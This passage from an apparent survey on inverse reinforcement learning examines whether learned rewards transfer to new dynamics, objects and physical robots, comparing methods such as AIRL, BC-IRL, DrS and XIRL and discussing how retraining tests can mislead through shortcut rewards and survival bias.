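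In the maze task, the agent had to visit three targets in any order, but the reward learned from a single maze favoured the expert's order of right, middle, left. If a wall blocked the right-hand target, this reward penalised the agent for collecting the others. More demonstrations in the same maze did not significantly improve the results, but with chosen mazes, they improved until about 25 demonstrations. The reward learned from the chosen mazes also encouraged the agent to collect the remaining targets when some were out of reach.

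Choosing the environments carefully takes a lot of computation because the number of policies to train grows with the square of the number of rounds. With five rounds, a run took between half a day and a full day on one machine.

### Too many levels for the expert

Procedurally generated games build a new level for every episode, so the learner sees a huge variety of environments. *Demonstration-Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov, 2020) describes how this variety can undermine adversarial reward learning. In its example, a game has 1 to 10 objects and 1 to 6 enemies, which makes 60 possible combinations. If the expert has played three of them and the learner plays all 60, the discriminator can identify the expert's data by counting objects and enemies. It can do this without considering behaviour, and the resulting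 reward is then useless for teaching the learner how to behave.

The researchers solve this by restricting reward learning to a small set of levels, with one expert demonstration for each. The learner plays only these levels, so the layout no longer distinguishes its play from the expert's. The set must still contain enough levels for the reward to work on other levels. Once the reward is learned, the researchers freeze it and train a new PPO agent on it in the full game.

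One study used state-only AIRL with neural networks in two games, MiniGrid and DeepCrawl, and reported that new agents came close to the expert's performance in the full game after a few demonstrations. It also made three changes to AIRL that should help retraining: it kept data from earlier policies, took the reward from an earlier point in training instead of the end, and gave all episodes the same length so that an agent could not escape negative rewards by ending the game. As in the original AIRL tests, GAIL's policy was moved to the new setting without retraining.

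This study suggests that, to benefit from varied environments, the learner should practise in the same ones as the expert. Otherwise, the discriminator may learn to recognise the environment instead of the behaviour. Kleine Buening and colleagues meet this condition by giving each environment its own discriminator, which compares the expert and the learner only in that environment.

### Rewards from abstracted states

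A robot with a disabled leg moves its legs differently from an undamaged robot, but its torso may move in much the same way. *Inversely Learning Transferable Rewards via Abstracted States* (Gui and Doshi, 2025) introduces TraIRL, a method that aims to learn such common features automatically. It uses a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each state into a short code and then reconstructs the state from it. The source environments share one encoder, but each has its own decoder. The discriminator compares the expert with the learner using only the codes, and its output guides the training of a state-only reward, much as in f-IRL.

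The tests are similar to the original disabled-ant test. The half-cheetah demonstrations came from one version with a disabled rear leg and another with a disabled front leg, and the target had no disabled legs. For the ant, the two sources and the target each had a different pair of disabled legs. SAC policies were then trained from scratch in the target environment on the frozen reward. The table gives their returns, with the share of the target expert's return in brackets. I2L is an earlier method for imitation under mismatched dynamics.

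| Method | Half-cheetah with no disability | Ant with legs 1 and 3 disabled |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL | 2,684 (35%) | 947 (28%) |
| f-IRL | 3,582 (47%) | 1,598 (47%) |
| I2L | 4,513 (59%) | 2,585 (77%) |
| TraIRL | 4,746 (63%) | 2,918 (87%) |
| Expert | 7,590 | 3,369 |

TraIRL came fairly close to the expert on the ant but not on the half-cheetah. Gui and Doshi suggest that the half-cheetah's reward focuses on the torso and doesn't encourage coordinated leg movement. The demonstrations may also have limited its speed. The experts on the disabled half-cheetahs had returns of only 5,052 and 5,499, and training a reward to reproduce the states they visited would not make it favour speeds that neither reached. On the ant, the source and target experts had nearly equal returns, so this problem would not arise.

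The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the abstraction, because TraIRL learned from two environments, whereas Gui and Doshi describe AIRL and f-IRL as relying on one. Running TraIRL on both environments without the encoder would show how much of the gain came from the extra environment.

The distances between environments offer indirect evidence that the codes capture common features. On the half-cheetah, replacing full states with codes reduced the distance between the two sources from 1.37 to 1.24, and the distances from each source to the target from 2.83 to 1.46 and from 2.10 to 1.59. These reductions differ in proportion, whereas an encoder that just produced smaller numbers would have reduced all three distances by the same proportion.

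Another test changed the task itself. Rewards were learned from a simulated robot feeding a person who either sat still or had tremors, then used to train new policies to scratch an itch. TraIRL's policy scored −3.8, against −1.2 for the expert and −10.1 for I2L. AIRL and f-IRL scored below −20, but they had already failed at feeding. Without a score for a random or motionless robot, it is hard to judge how much of the scratching task TraIRL's policy had learned.

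### New combinations of body and goal

In *ConTraIRL*, Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026) study target tasks that combine a body and a goal the learner has seen before, but never together. For example, a learner might see a half-cheetah run forwards using only its front leg and walk forwards using only its back leg, and then have to walk forwards using only its front leg. Their neural networks learn one code for the dynamics and another for the goal. The reward is the similarity between the agent's dynamics code and the average dynamics code of experts with the same body, plus the similarity between its goal code and the average goal code of experts with the same goal.

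The experiments used four simulated robots and varied which legs or joints worked and the direction or speed of movement. The ant had 44 source combinations and 12 target combinations, the half-cheetah and Walker2d each had 9 source and 3 target combinations, and the swimmer had 3 of each. On the targets, ConTraIRL reached 93% of the expert's return for the ant, 95% for the half-cheetah, 96% for Walker2d and 97% for the swimmer, while TraIRL reached between 50% and 57%. When the goal stayed fixed and only the body changed, both methods reached at least 96%, so using separate codes for body and goal helped only with new combinations of the two.

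ConTraIRL trains a policy in the target environment while the reward is still changing, so these scores measure that policy's performance and do not come from a retraining test. The method also receives expert data from the target, normally 20% of the states in one demonstration. On the half-cheetah, its share of the expert's return fell from 95% to 53% with half as many of these states, and to 4% with none. The other methods received the same target states, and the best of them came within 3 to 7 points of ConTraIRL on every robot. Success here therefore depends on a demonstration from the target, which a transferable reward is supposed to make unnecessary.

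ConTraIRL also needs the designer to write rules that divide each behaviour into 20 stages and label every state with its stage. The rules use quantities such as joint positions, speeds and elapsed time, and they differ between bodies so that the same label always means the same stage. They give the learner information about which parts of two different gaits correspond, although they are not rewards. The designer would have to write new rules for a new kind of damage to the robot before ConTraIRL could learn from it.

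## Robot manipulation and tests on physical robots

Tests on robot arms involve changes that the maze and simulated walker tests did not, such as a new object to grasp or a move from a simulator to a real machine. In simulation, researchers have used frozen rewards to train new policies to reach goals and handle objects that were missing when the reward was learned. There is much less evidence from physical robots. In a hardware test from 2016, researchers reused learned rewards after moving the target of each task. The robot still placed a dish correctly every time, but its success rate at pouring fell to 34%, even though the dynamics had not changed.

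### Three meanings of transfer

Robotics researchers use the word "transfer" for three different experiments:

- In reward reuse, they freeze a learned reward and train a new policy on it for new objects, starting positions or goals.
- In policy deployment, they train a policy on a learned reward in simulation and then run the finished policy on a physical robot.
- In on-robot training, they train a policy on the physical robot itself, with a reward learned elsewhere.

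Reward reuse and on-robot training test the reward directly, because a policy has to learn from it in the new setting. In policy deployment, the reward has finished its work before the robot moves. Da, Turnau and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL*, define the gap between simulation and reality as

G(π) = ψ_sim(π) − ψ_real(π),

where ψ is any measure of how well the policy π performs. A policy trained on a bad reward might succeed 20% of the time in the simulator and 20% on the robot. Its gap would be zero. A policy trained on a perfect reward could have a large gap because the simulator got friction wrong. The size of the gap therefore reveals little about the reward.

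New starts and goals also leave the dynamics unchanged, because the same action in the same state still has the same result. They test whether the reward is sensible in states the demonstrations did not cover. A new object can change the dynamics, since the same push moves a stiff tap less than a loose one.

### A reward judged by the policy it produces

Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *BC-IRL*, argue that maximum-entropy rewards fit the demonstrated paths too closely and give little guidance elsewhere. Their method adjusts the reward according to what it teaches the policy. Each round has four steps:

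1. The policy acts, and the current reward scores the states it visits.
2. PPO updates the policy on those scores, changing its parameters from θ to θ′.
3. The algorithm compares the updated policy's actions with the expert's in the demonstrated states. The loss is the average of (π_θ′(s) − a)², where a is the expert's action.
4. It differentiates this loss back through the PPO update, finds how each reward parameter affected the new policy, and changes the reward to reduce the loss.

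The loss in step 3 is the one behavioural cloning uses, but here it trains only the reward.

Suppose an agent starts at position 0 on a line and the expert moves it to 1. The current policy moves it by m on average, with m = 0, and tries moves of +0.5 and −0.5. Leaving out details of PPO, one policy update gives

m′ = m + c × (R(0.5) − R(−0.5)),

where c is a positive constant. The loss is (m′ − 1)², so m′ needs to grow, and the reward update raises R(0.5) and lowers R(−0.5). The expert visited neither position. A maximum-entropy update would lower both rewards, because only the learner had been there.

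The method needs the expert's actions as well as states, and a reinforcement learning algorithm whose policy update depends directly on the reward, which rules out SAC. Each round continues from the previous policy, so the reward only has to improve the policy's next update. The loss does not ensure that the final reward can train a new policy from scratch.

In the first test, a point had to reach the centre of a square, with one demonstration from each corner. The maximum-entropy rewards formed an X along the four demonstrated paths and were almost uniformly low elsewhere. BC-IRL's reward rose towards the centre from every side. The researchers then trained new policies from starting positions that did not overlap with the old ones. The table gives the squared distance from the goal at the end of an episode, with standard errors over three seeds where they exceed 0.03. Guided cost learning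 is the maximum-entropy method used in the 2016 hardware test.

| Method | Co-trained policy | New policy, old starts | New policy, new starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.53 ± 0.78 |
| f-IRL | 0.07 | 0.08 | 1.04 ± 0.15 |
| Exact MaxEnt IRL | none | 0.30 ± 0.40 | 0.36 ± 0.62 |
| Guided cost learning | 0.00 | 2.07 ± 0.09 | 1.60 ± 0.08 |

f-IRL gives the clearest evidence for the argument, because its reward trained good policies from the old starts and poor ones from the new starts. AIRL's average also got worse, but with such a large error it is weak evidence. Guided cost learning had already failed from the old starts, so its last column adds nothing about new ones.

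AIRL's reward had nearly the right optimum but guided training poorly. With three times as much training, new policies reached the centre of the X and finished at a squared distance of 0.08.

BC-IRL did less well when an obstacle blocked the way to the centre. Its co-trained policy finished at 0.08, but new policies averaged 0.62 from the same starts and 0.79 ± 0.65 from new starts. Exact MaxEnt IRL scored 0.83 ± 0.01 from the new starts. With an error of 0.65, the two methods are indistinguishable there, though Szot and colleagues count the result as a further win for BC-IRL. We would expect new policies to do worse than the co-trained one if the final reward suited a skilled policy better than an untrained one. A hand-written reward for getting closer to the goal also trained better policies than BC-IRL's reward did.

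### Unseen goals for a robot arm

The main test used a simulated Fetch robot with a seven-joint arm. The robot had to bring its hand within 10 cm of a goal in 20 steps. During reward learning, the goals came from a cube with 20 cm sides, and the algorithms received 100 demonstrations. The researchers then froze the rewards and trained new PPO policies with goals from larger cubes. The largest cube had 55 cm sides and about 21 times the original volume. The table gives success rates.

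| Side of goal cube | BC-IRL, new policy | AIRL, new policy | BC-IRL, old policy | AIRL, old policy | Cloned policy | GAIL policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% | 94% | 89% | 86% | 88% |
| 40 cm | 100% | 94% | 70% | 57% | 56% | 58% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% | 48% | 38% | 35% | 37% |

In the 40 cm cube, retraining on AIRL's frozen reward succeeded 94% of the time, compared with 57% for the transferred policy, which shows that retraining on a frozen reward can outperform transferring a policy. In the largest cube, retraining kept this advantage with BC-IRL's reward but not with AIRL's. An appendix gives AIRL's success rate there as 38% instead of 34%, but BC-IRL's was about twice as high on either figure. Excluding the starts and goals seen during reward learning made little difference, with success rates of 78% for BC-IRL and 34% for AIRL in the largest cube.

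The table lacks an oracle, so it is unclear whether BC-IRL's missing 24% came from the reward or from goals that PPO could not learn to reach in a million steps.

In a further experiment, the researchers continued training the old policies on the frozen rewards. With a 25 cm cube and the earlier starts and goals excluded, AIRL's old policy succeeded 74% of the time before this training and 5% afterwards. New policies trained on AIRL's reward in the same setting succeeded almost every time. The reward alone therefore can't explain the drop, and the old policy or the way its training resumed must have contributed. Arnob's transfer tests also continued from an old policy, so they may have made AIRL's reward look worse than it was for the same reason.

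On a second simulated robot, which had three fingers with three joints each, BC-IRL again beat AIRL from new starting positions. In the widest test, the final squared distance from the goal was 0.0061 for BC-IRL and 0.0117 for AIRL. But AIRL was also worse under the original conditions, where the distance was 0.002 for BC-IRL and 0.007 for AIRL. The distance grew by a similar amount for both methods, so this result shows that BC-IRL's reward was already more accurate under the original conditions, but it is little evidence about how well that reward generalises.

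All these robots kept the same bodies and physics, and Szot and colleagues ran none of the tests on hardware. The results show how well the rewards generalize to new states, which also matters when dynamics change, since new dynamics often take an agent to such states. They don't show whether a BC-IRL reward encodes the old dynamics, though taking only the state as input should help prevent that.

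### Reusable rewards for new objects

Mu, Liu and Su (2024), in *DrS*, changed the objects between learning the reward and retraining. Their method trains the discriminator to distinguish successful attempts from failed ones, rather than expert data from the policy's data as in GAIL. Successes and failures stay different however good the policy becomes, so the discriminator doesn't have to end up giving every input the same score. The method also stores old attempts, which keeps failures in the data.

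For longer tasks, DrS divides the work into stages. Opening a cabinet door, for example, involves grasping the handle, pulling the door open and letting it come to rest. Simple tests written by the experimenter detect which stage the robot has reached. Each stage k has its own discriminator D_k, trained to distinguish attempts that got past stage k from those that did not. The reward is

R(s′) = k + α tanh(D_k(s′)), with α = 1/3.

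Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the reward is between about 0.67 and 1.33 in stage 1 and between about 1.67 and 2.33 in stage 2. So the robot always gets more for reaching the next stage than for any behaviour within the current one.

The researchers learned rewards on one set of simulated objects and used them to train new SAC policies on another:

| Task | Objects for reward learning | New objects |
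|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 74 | about 1,600 |
| Turn a tap | 10 | 50 |
| Open a cabinet door | 4 | 6 |

They excluded cabinets with a single door because a robot could solve those by kicking the side of the door.

On the first two tasks, new policies trained on DrS rewards did about as well as policies trained on hand-written rewards. On the cabinet doors, they did worse than policies trained on hand-written rewards but better than those trained on any other learned reward. Using only the stage number k as the reward had limited success, so the discriminators added useful guidance.

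The comparison with GAIL is more direct than in the original AIRL paper. On pick and place, Mu and colleagues added GAIL's frozen reward to the stage number, tried several weightings, and trained new policies on the sum. GAIL learned the original task about as well as DrS, but its reward failed to train policies on the new objects. DrS also needed its intermediate stages. Without them, its reward failed on the new objects too, even though its discriminator still compared successes with failures and so avoided GAIL's vanishing signal.

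The researchers did not retrain policies on the original objects, so the change of objects may not have caused either failure.

DrS also has to learn less than IRL does, because the experimenter supplies the goal. The stage number remains part of the reward on the new objects, and the final stage is the true definition of success. The discriminators only help the robot reach that goal. Supplying the goal this way makes the method practical. The hand-written reward for the cabinet took over 100 lines of code and more than a month of work, while DrS needed two short tests. But its success is not evidence that demonstrations alone can reveal a goal that still applies when the objects change.

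### LFIRL and the missing offset

A method from 2026 avoids the usual loop of updating the reward, training a policy on it and updating it again. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, start with a diffusion policy, a network that generates an action by gradually refining random noise. The network trains once, on the demonstrations, and learns in which direction to change an action to make it more like the expert's. For an expert that acts with an entropy bonus of weight ε, this direction also shows how the action's value Q changes:

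∇ₐ log π(a|s) = (1/ε) ∇ₐ Q(s, a).

(This is the simple case, where the expert has no prior preference between actions.) The method, LFIRL, fits Q to these slopes. Slopes show which of two actions in a state is better but not how good the state is, so Q remains uncertain by an offset b(s). LFIRL estimates this offset in a second stage and then computes the reward as

r = Q(s, a) + b(s) − γ[V(s′) + b(s′)].

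The offset b has the same form in this formula as a shaping term with potential −b, so demonstrations can't determine it. LFIRL chooses b by keeping the rewards small and setting the value of terminal states to zero, which are reasonable conventions but not facts about the expert's goal. The final reward network also takes the state and action as input but not the next state, so any leftover shaping would be tied to the old dynamics, as it was in the blocked corridor.

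Chen and colleagues trained SAC policies on the frozen rewards only in the original environments, so they did not test whether the rewards transfer to new ones. For three mazes, they also measured how closely the learned reward matched the true one on the same states and actions.

| Maze | Success rate of SAC policy | Linear correlation with true reward | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-shaped | 98% | 0.83 | 0.91 |
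| Medium | 39% | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Large | 31% | 0.84 | 0.87 |

The reward for the large maze had the highest linear correlation but produced the least successful policies. Either the correlation doesn't capture errors that matter, or SAC could not learn to navigate a large maze in the time allowed. Training SAC on the true reward, as an oracle, would distinguish between these explanations.

In Franka Kitchen, a simulated arm has to complete four household subtasks, and the score is the average number completed. Chen and colleagues report that LFIRL was the best or nearly the best method in most settings, both here and in the mazes. The plots show LFIRL's final score beside the other methods' learning curves, so it is hard to tell whether those curves also came from new policies.

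On two harder tasks, the researchers counted how often each learned reward correctly classified trajectories as good or bad, instead of training a policy on it. The tasks were Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, and a simulated hand turning a pen. Classifying trajectories is an easier test than retraining, because a new policy could find spuriously high rewards that may appear in neither the good nor the bad trajectories.

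The need to tune LFIRL is another obstacle to using it where the true goal is unknown. The method requires the expert's action to score higher than slightly altered actions by a fixed margin. In the U-shaped maze, the success rate was 98% with a margin of 1, but 57% with a margin of 0.5 and 61% with a margin of 2. The researchers could compare these margins because they knew the true success rates.

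### A physical game and an unused discriminator

KlaskTron is a robot version of Klask, a table-top game in which each player uses a magnet under the board to move a peg and tries to knock a ball into the other player's goal. It costs less than $2,500 to build. Its simulator uses a neural network, trained on data from the real motors, to reproduce their friction and delays. The simulated and physical versions have the same inputs and outputs, so a policy can run on either without modification.

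*KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) tests imitation learning on the platform. The GAIL agent played poorly. It settled into waiting near the centre, and in games against itself it scored about 0.12 goals per episode and lost its own peg in the goal in 20% of episodes. It outscored a cloned policy by about 1.36 goals to 1, so the cloned policy was also weak.

The researchers then tested GAIL's discriminator by taking recorded expert moves, changing only the distance between the peg and the ball, and measuring its output. The output fell steadily as the distance grew, with a rank correlation of −1. Staying near the ball is sensible, and the hand-written reward used to train the expert also encouraged it.

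But the discriminator's probability that the move came from the expert stayed between 0.50 and 0.52 over the whole range of distances. With GAIL's usual reward, −log(1 − D), this corresponds to rewards between about 0.69 and 0.74, and the agent did not learn to exploit the difference.

Sohm and colleagues warn against concluding that the small range caused the poor play. The expert's speed limit was 0.2 metres per second, whereas GAIL's agent could move at 1.0 and did so on 99.65% of steps. A discriminator could therefore tell the two apart by speed, without using any information about the ball. The researchers also stopped updating the discriminator whenever it recognised more than 75% of the agent's moves, which may have helped keep its outputs near 0.5. A repeat with equal speed limits would be a fairer test of GAIL. Because the agent trained while the discriminator was still changing,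 the experiment does not show what a new policy would learn from the frozen version.

Only two policies in the comparison ran on the physical board. The expert was trained with PPO in simulation on a hand-written reward, and the other policy was cloned from five million steps of the expert's simulated play. Together they played for 7.3 minutes against a human opponent. Both worked without further training, but the pegs moved at about half their simulated speed, and the cloned policy engaged the ball 31% less often than the expert.

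KlaskTron-IL's hardware tests deployed two policies, neither of which was trained on a learned reward. GAIL never ran on the physical board, partly because its commands were up to five times faster than those used to build the motor model. KlaskTron-IL is a good platform for testing learned rewards on hardware, but it has not yet been used that way.

### Guided cost learning on the PR2

*Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016), the oldest of these hardware experiments, taught a PR2, a two-armed research robot, to place a dish in a rack and to pour almonds from one cup into another. People demonstrated each task 25 to 30 times by guiding the robot's arm. The method learned a cost (a negative reward) while it trained a controller on the robot. When the researchers used a hand-written cost for the dish task, the robot moved so aggressively that it cracked a plate.

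They then moved the target and compared two ways of relearning the task. In the first, they kept the learned cost fixed and optimised a new controller on it. In the second, they ran the whole method at the new position, so the cost could continue to change.

| Task | Fixed cost, new controller | Cost still learning |
|---|---|---|
| Dish in rack | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring almonds | 34% | 84.7% |

The pouring figures are averages over two cup positions. The robot could learn to pour at these positions, since it usually succeeded when the cost could adapt, so the frozen cost was either wrong or too hard to optimise. A difference in the cost network's inputs may explain why the frozen cost worked better for the dish. In that task, the network received the gripper's position relative to the target, so its input changed little when the target moved. For pouring, it had to locate the cup from camera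 images.

Finn and colleagues concluded that the learned cost functions for complex skills explained the demonstrations only locally and were difficult to optimise from scratch under new conditions. They pointed out that users could keep the policy and discard the cost function. This was an early example on hardware of a pattern McKinney and colleagues later studied in simulation, where a learned reward works for the policy trained alongside it but not for training a new one. Szot and colleagues found the same fault in Finn and colleagues' method seven years later, using a point-mass test.

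Of the three meanings of transfer, this was reward reuse for new goals, tested on a physical robot. The arm and the objects did not change.

### Rewards from videos of other bodies

A person and a robot can do the same job with very different movements, so a reward learned from videos of people must not depend on which body performs the task. *XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) trains an image encoder to recognise progress through a task. Training takes a frame from one video, finds the most similar point in a second video, and then finds the closest match to that point in the first video. The loss is the squared distance between the starting frame and the final match, so starting at frame 30 and returning to frame 34 gives a loss of 4² = 16. Giving similar codes to similar stages of the task can reduce this loss, even when different bodies perform the task at different speeds.

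The researchers froze the encoder φ and used the reward

r(s) = −(1/κ) × ‖φ(s) − g‖²,

where g is the average code of the final frames and κ sets the scale. The reward therefore depends only on what the camera sees and increases as the scene approaches a finished task.

"XIRL: Cross-embodiment Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested reward functions learned from videos in a two-dimensional sweeping game with four bodies: three sticks of different lengths and a gripper with two movable arms. The bodies need different strategies, and an average demonstration took 48 steps with the longest stick and 111 with the gripper. New SAC policies were then trained on the frozen rewards, using bodies missing from the videos. In some cases they learned faster than policies trained on the true reward, which was given only at the end of an episode.

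This reuses a reward under changed dynamics and is the closest counterpart in manipulation to the disabled ant, but all the learning took place in simulation. Zakka and colleagues also learned a reward from videos of real people, but they used it to train a simulated Sawyer robot arm.

*GenFlowRL* (2025) tested its reward on a physical robot arm but did not train a policy on the arm. The reward compares the movement of objects in a robot's attempt with their movement in human demonstrations. In a case study with five hand demonstrations for each of four tasks, including pouring and folding, the researchers ran pre-planned movements on an xArm7 robot. The reward rose steadily as the robot followed the human's motion. This is a useful check, but it covered only movements that were meant to succeed. The case study did not examine what reward a policy would get for the many bad attempts it would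 make while learning by trial and error.

### Learning on the robot in 2026

Three studies from 2026 trained policies on physical robots with learned rewards. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) used demonstrations to improve the prompt of a vision-language model, which can judge images against a written instruction. The study then used the model's judgements as the reward for training a robot to put a lid on a pot. Over three seeds, the resulting policies succeeded about as often as those trained with a hand-defined success test. Without the demonstrations, the model often classified failures as successes, and the policy learned less. After about 100 episodes, the success rate was 20% higher with the improved reward.

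The experiment includes a proper oracle, trained on the same robot with the true reward, which most hardware studies lack. But it covers only one task and compares rewards without varying the dynamics. The policies also trained with RLPD, an algorithm that mixes earlier recordings into its training data, so they had more help than a new policy learning from the reward alone.

*TwinBridge* (2026) comes closer to testing a change of dynamics. It trains a visual predictor on simulated images and labelled real ones to recognise events and progress in laboratory tasks, then uses it as a frozen reward model while the robot learns in the real laboratory. However, the predictor learns from simulated event signals and human labels, not by inferring an expert's goal. The method also transfers a policy from the simulation, so its results cannot show how well the reward alone would train a policy from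 scratch.

In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), a physical Franka arm learned to pick up a carrot and put away a shuttlecock, using a reward learned from its own attempts. Every run began with a policy fine-tuned on 20 or 60 expert demonstrations, so that all the reward methods started from the same point. This is a fair way to compare rewards for improving a competent policy, but it does not test the early stage of training, where frozen rewards have often failed.

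The table classifies the experiments that involved a physical robot, together with XIRL.

| Study | Origin of the reward | Where the policy trained | Meaning of transfer | Main limit as a test of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Guided Cost Learning* | Demonstrations | Physical robot | Reward reuse | Only the target moved |
| Zakka and colleagues | Videos of other bodies | Simulation | Reward reuse | No physical robot |
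| *GenFlowRL* | Human hand demonstrations | None trained on the robot | None | Scored planned movements only |
| Sohm and colleagues | Hand-written, or no reward | Simulation | Policy deployment | No learned reward on hardware |
| *From Demonstrations to Rewards* | Vision-language model and demonstrations | Physical robot | On-robot training | Dynamics not varied |
| *TwinBridge* | Simulated signals and human labels | Physical robot | On-robot training | Policy transferred too |
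| *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* | The robot's own attempts | Physical robot | On-robot training | Started from a fine-tuned policy |

None of these studies learned a reward from demonstrations, froze it, changed the dynamics and trained a new policy from scratch on a physical robot, as the disabled-ant test did in simulation. However, the studies are examples, not a complete list.

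The difficulty of training on physical robots is a large part of the reason. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists slow practice, expensive resets, worn equipment and safety risks, and concludes that large-scale random exploration on physical robots is generally impractical. KlaskTron's simulator completes 20 million PPO steps in about 12 minutes. Its physical board runs at 50 steps per second, so the same practice would take about 111 hours of uninterrupted play, and five seeds would take more than three weeks.

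Experimenters can shorten training by starting from a trained policy or adding recordings of earlier behaviour, as the 2026 studies did. The robot may then succeed because of that head start, even if the learned reward is poor. Repeating the run with the same head start and a constant reward would show how much the learned reward contributed.

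## What a retraining score leaves undetermined

A retraining test scores a policy, and the experimenter uses that score to draw a conclusion about the reward that trained it. The conclusion can be wrong, because a reward with the wrong rule can train a good policy and a sound reward can train a poor one.

### Wrong rules that train good policies

*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) examined reward networks to find out what rule they had learned. The first environment was a small grid, given to the network as 11 × 11 greyscale images, in which the agent earned 1 for moving onto a goal block in one of two corners and 0 otherwise. The learning problem was unusually easy because the network trained directly on the true reward of each transition in an expert's recordings, instead of having to infer the reward from behaviour.

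Applying the true rule requires an image from before the move, to locate the goal, and one from after it, to check that the agent covers the goal. Michaud and colleagues measured how strongly each pixel affected the output and found that the network depended mainly on the second image. They guessed that it had learned the shortcut of outputting 0 if a goal block is visible and 1 if none is. The agent hides the block by standing on it, so the shortcut gives the right answer in ordinary play. They confirmed the guess with hand-made images. The network output about 1 when the goal block was deleted, although the agent had reached nothing, and about 0 when a second block was added and the agent reached the first.

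The researchers then trained new PPO policies on this reward in a grid with goals in both corners. The reward's values were now wrong, at about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere, but the policies did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward. The learned reward still rises at a goal because the agent covers one of the two goal blocks, leaving fewer visible. It would therefore have passed a retraining test in this target environment. Michaud and colleagues also describe a grid where it would fail, because an object there removes all the goal blocks when the agent reaches it. An agent trained on the learned reward would go to that object and earn a true return of 0.

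The reward network for the Atari game Seaquest used a similar shortcut, depending mostly on the score display. Removing the display made the network's output noisy, but a new policy trained on that output still scored 540, against 934 for a policy trained on the true reward. With the display present, the figures were 712 and 1,746. Removing the display therefore raised the learned-reward policy's score from 41% to 58% of the true-reward policy's. The rise means little without a measure of spread, but the retraining score clearly did not reveal that the network had lost its main source of information.

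Gleave and colleagues give a simple example of how an incorrect reward can pass a retraining test. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A under either reward, so the test doesn't detect the error. If a change in the environment then blocks A, an agent following the learned reward goes to C, the user's last choice.

### Survival bias

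A reward can also score well without any information about the goal. Suppose an episode ends when the robot falls or after 1,000 steps, and the reward is +1 at every step. A robot that falls after 50 steps earns 50, and one that stays up earns 1,000. With a discount factor of 0.99, the returns are about 39 and 100. Training therefore teaches the robot to stay up, but only because of the rule that ends the episode when it falls.

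In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) trained a policy on Hopper using the reward from an untrained GAIL discriminator. The discriminator always output 0.5, so the reward was a constant 0.69. The policy reached a return of about 1,000, which was a third of the expert's but better than that of a policy cloned from demonstrations. Hopper's true reward includes about 1 point per step for staying upright, so a robot that stood still for 1,000 steps would score about the same.

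The same bias does harm when the expert finishes quickly. In that paper's example, the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, which ends the episode. The learner goes back from state 2 to state 1 once before finishing. The best discriminator for these two paths gives GAIL rewards of 0.69 for the step from 1 to 2, 1.10 for entering the goal and 0 for going back. With γ = 0.99, the expert's path earns 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78, while the learner's path earns 2.44.

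Other versions of GAIL use log D as the reward, which is never positive and so favours ending the episode early. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) compared several rewards on five tasks in small grid worlds. In the last three tasks, the agent can also end the episode by failing, for example by touching lava. The table gives success rates over three seeds with 20 episodes each.

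| Reward | Reach a goal | Unlock a door, reach a goal | Open the red door of four | Open red, then blue | Reach a goal past lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant +0.69 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant −0.69 | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| −log(1 − D), learned | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| log D, learned | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Kostrikov and colleagues' method | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
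| log D − log(1 − D), learned | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

The rows with constants are retraining tests of an empty reward, and one of these rewards passed the first task perfectly. (The learned rewards were still changing while their policies trained.)

Kostrikov and colleagues propose learning a reward for the state that follows the end of an episode, so that ending is no longer worth 0 by default. Jena and colleagues object that this remedy does not distinguish good endings from bad ones. With four doors, the method succeeded 26% of the time, about as often as opening a door at random would.

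A broader objection, made in the documentation of the imitation library, is that the remedy only lets every algorithm exploit the ending rule equally well. The documentation recommends fixed-length episodes, and by default the library will not train GAIL or AIRL without them. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) had already taken this precaution. It removed the rule that ended an episode after a fall and added a penalty instead, which the agent had to learn about from feedback.

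The bias can depend on the implementation of the algorithm. In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) ran three implementations of GAIL on a task where every step gives a reward of +1 and on an otherwise identical task where every step gives −1. Two implementations matched the expert on the first task and did worse than random on the second. The third succeeded on the second task and failed on the first.

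Survival bias cannot explain all the successes in retraining. Ni and colleagues report 102% of the expert's return on half-cheetah, where episodes have a fixed length and survival bias cannot arise. On Hopper they report 93%, far above the third that a constant reward achieved. Sapora and colleagues' plain IRL rewards are harder to judge. If their episodes ended when the robot fell, policies that had learned only to stay up would have produced similar learning curves on three of the robots.

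### Sound rewards with low scores

*Learning to Locomote* (2020) reports an experiment in which even a perfect reward would have failed a retraining test. The researchers trained a two-legged walker with a bonus of 0, 1 or 5 for each step it stayed up, then tested every policy on the reward without the bonus. The policy trained with a bonus of 0 was therefore tested on the same reward it was trained on, yet it did much worse than the policy trained with a bonus of 1, because a basic walking gait was too hard to discover without a bonus. With a bonus of 5, the algorithm exploited the bonus and neglected the rest of the reward.

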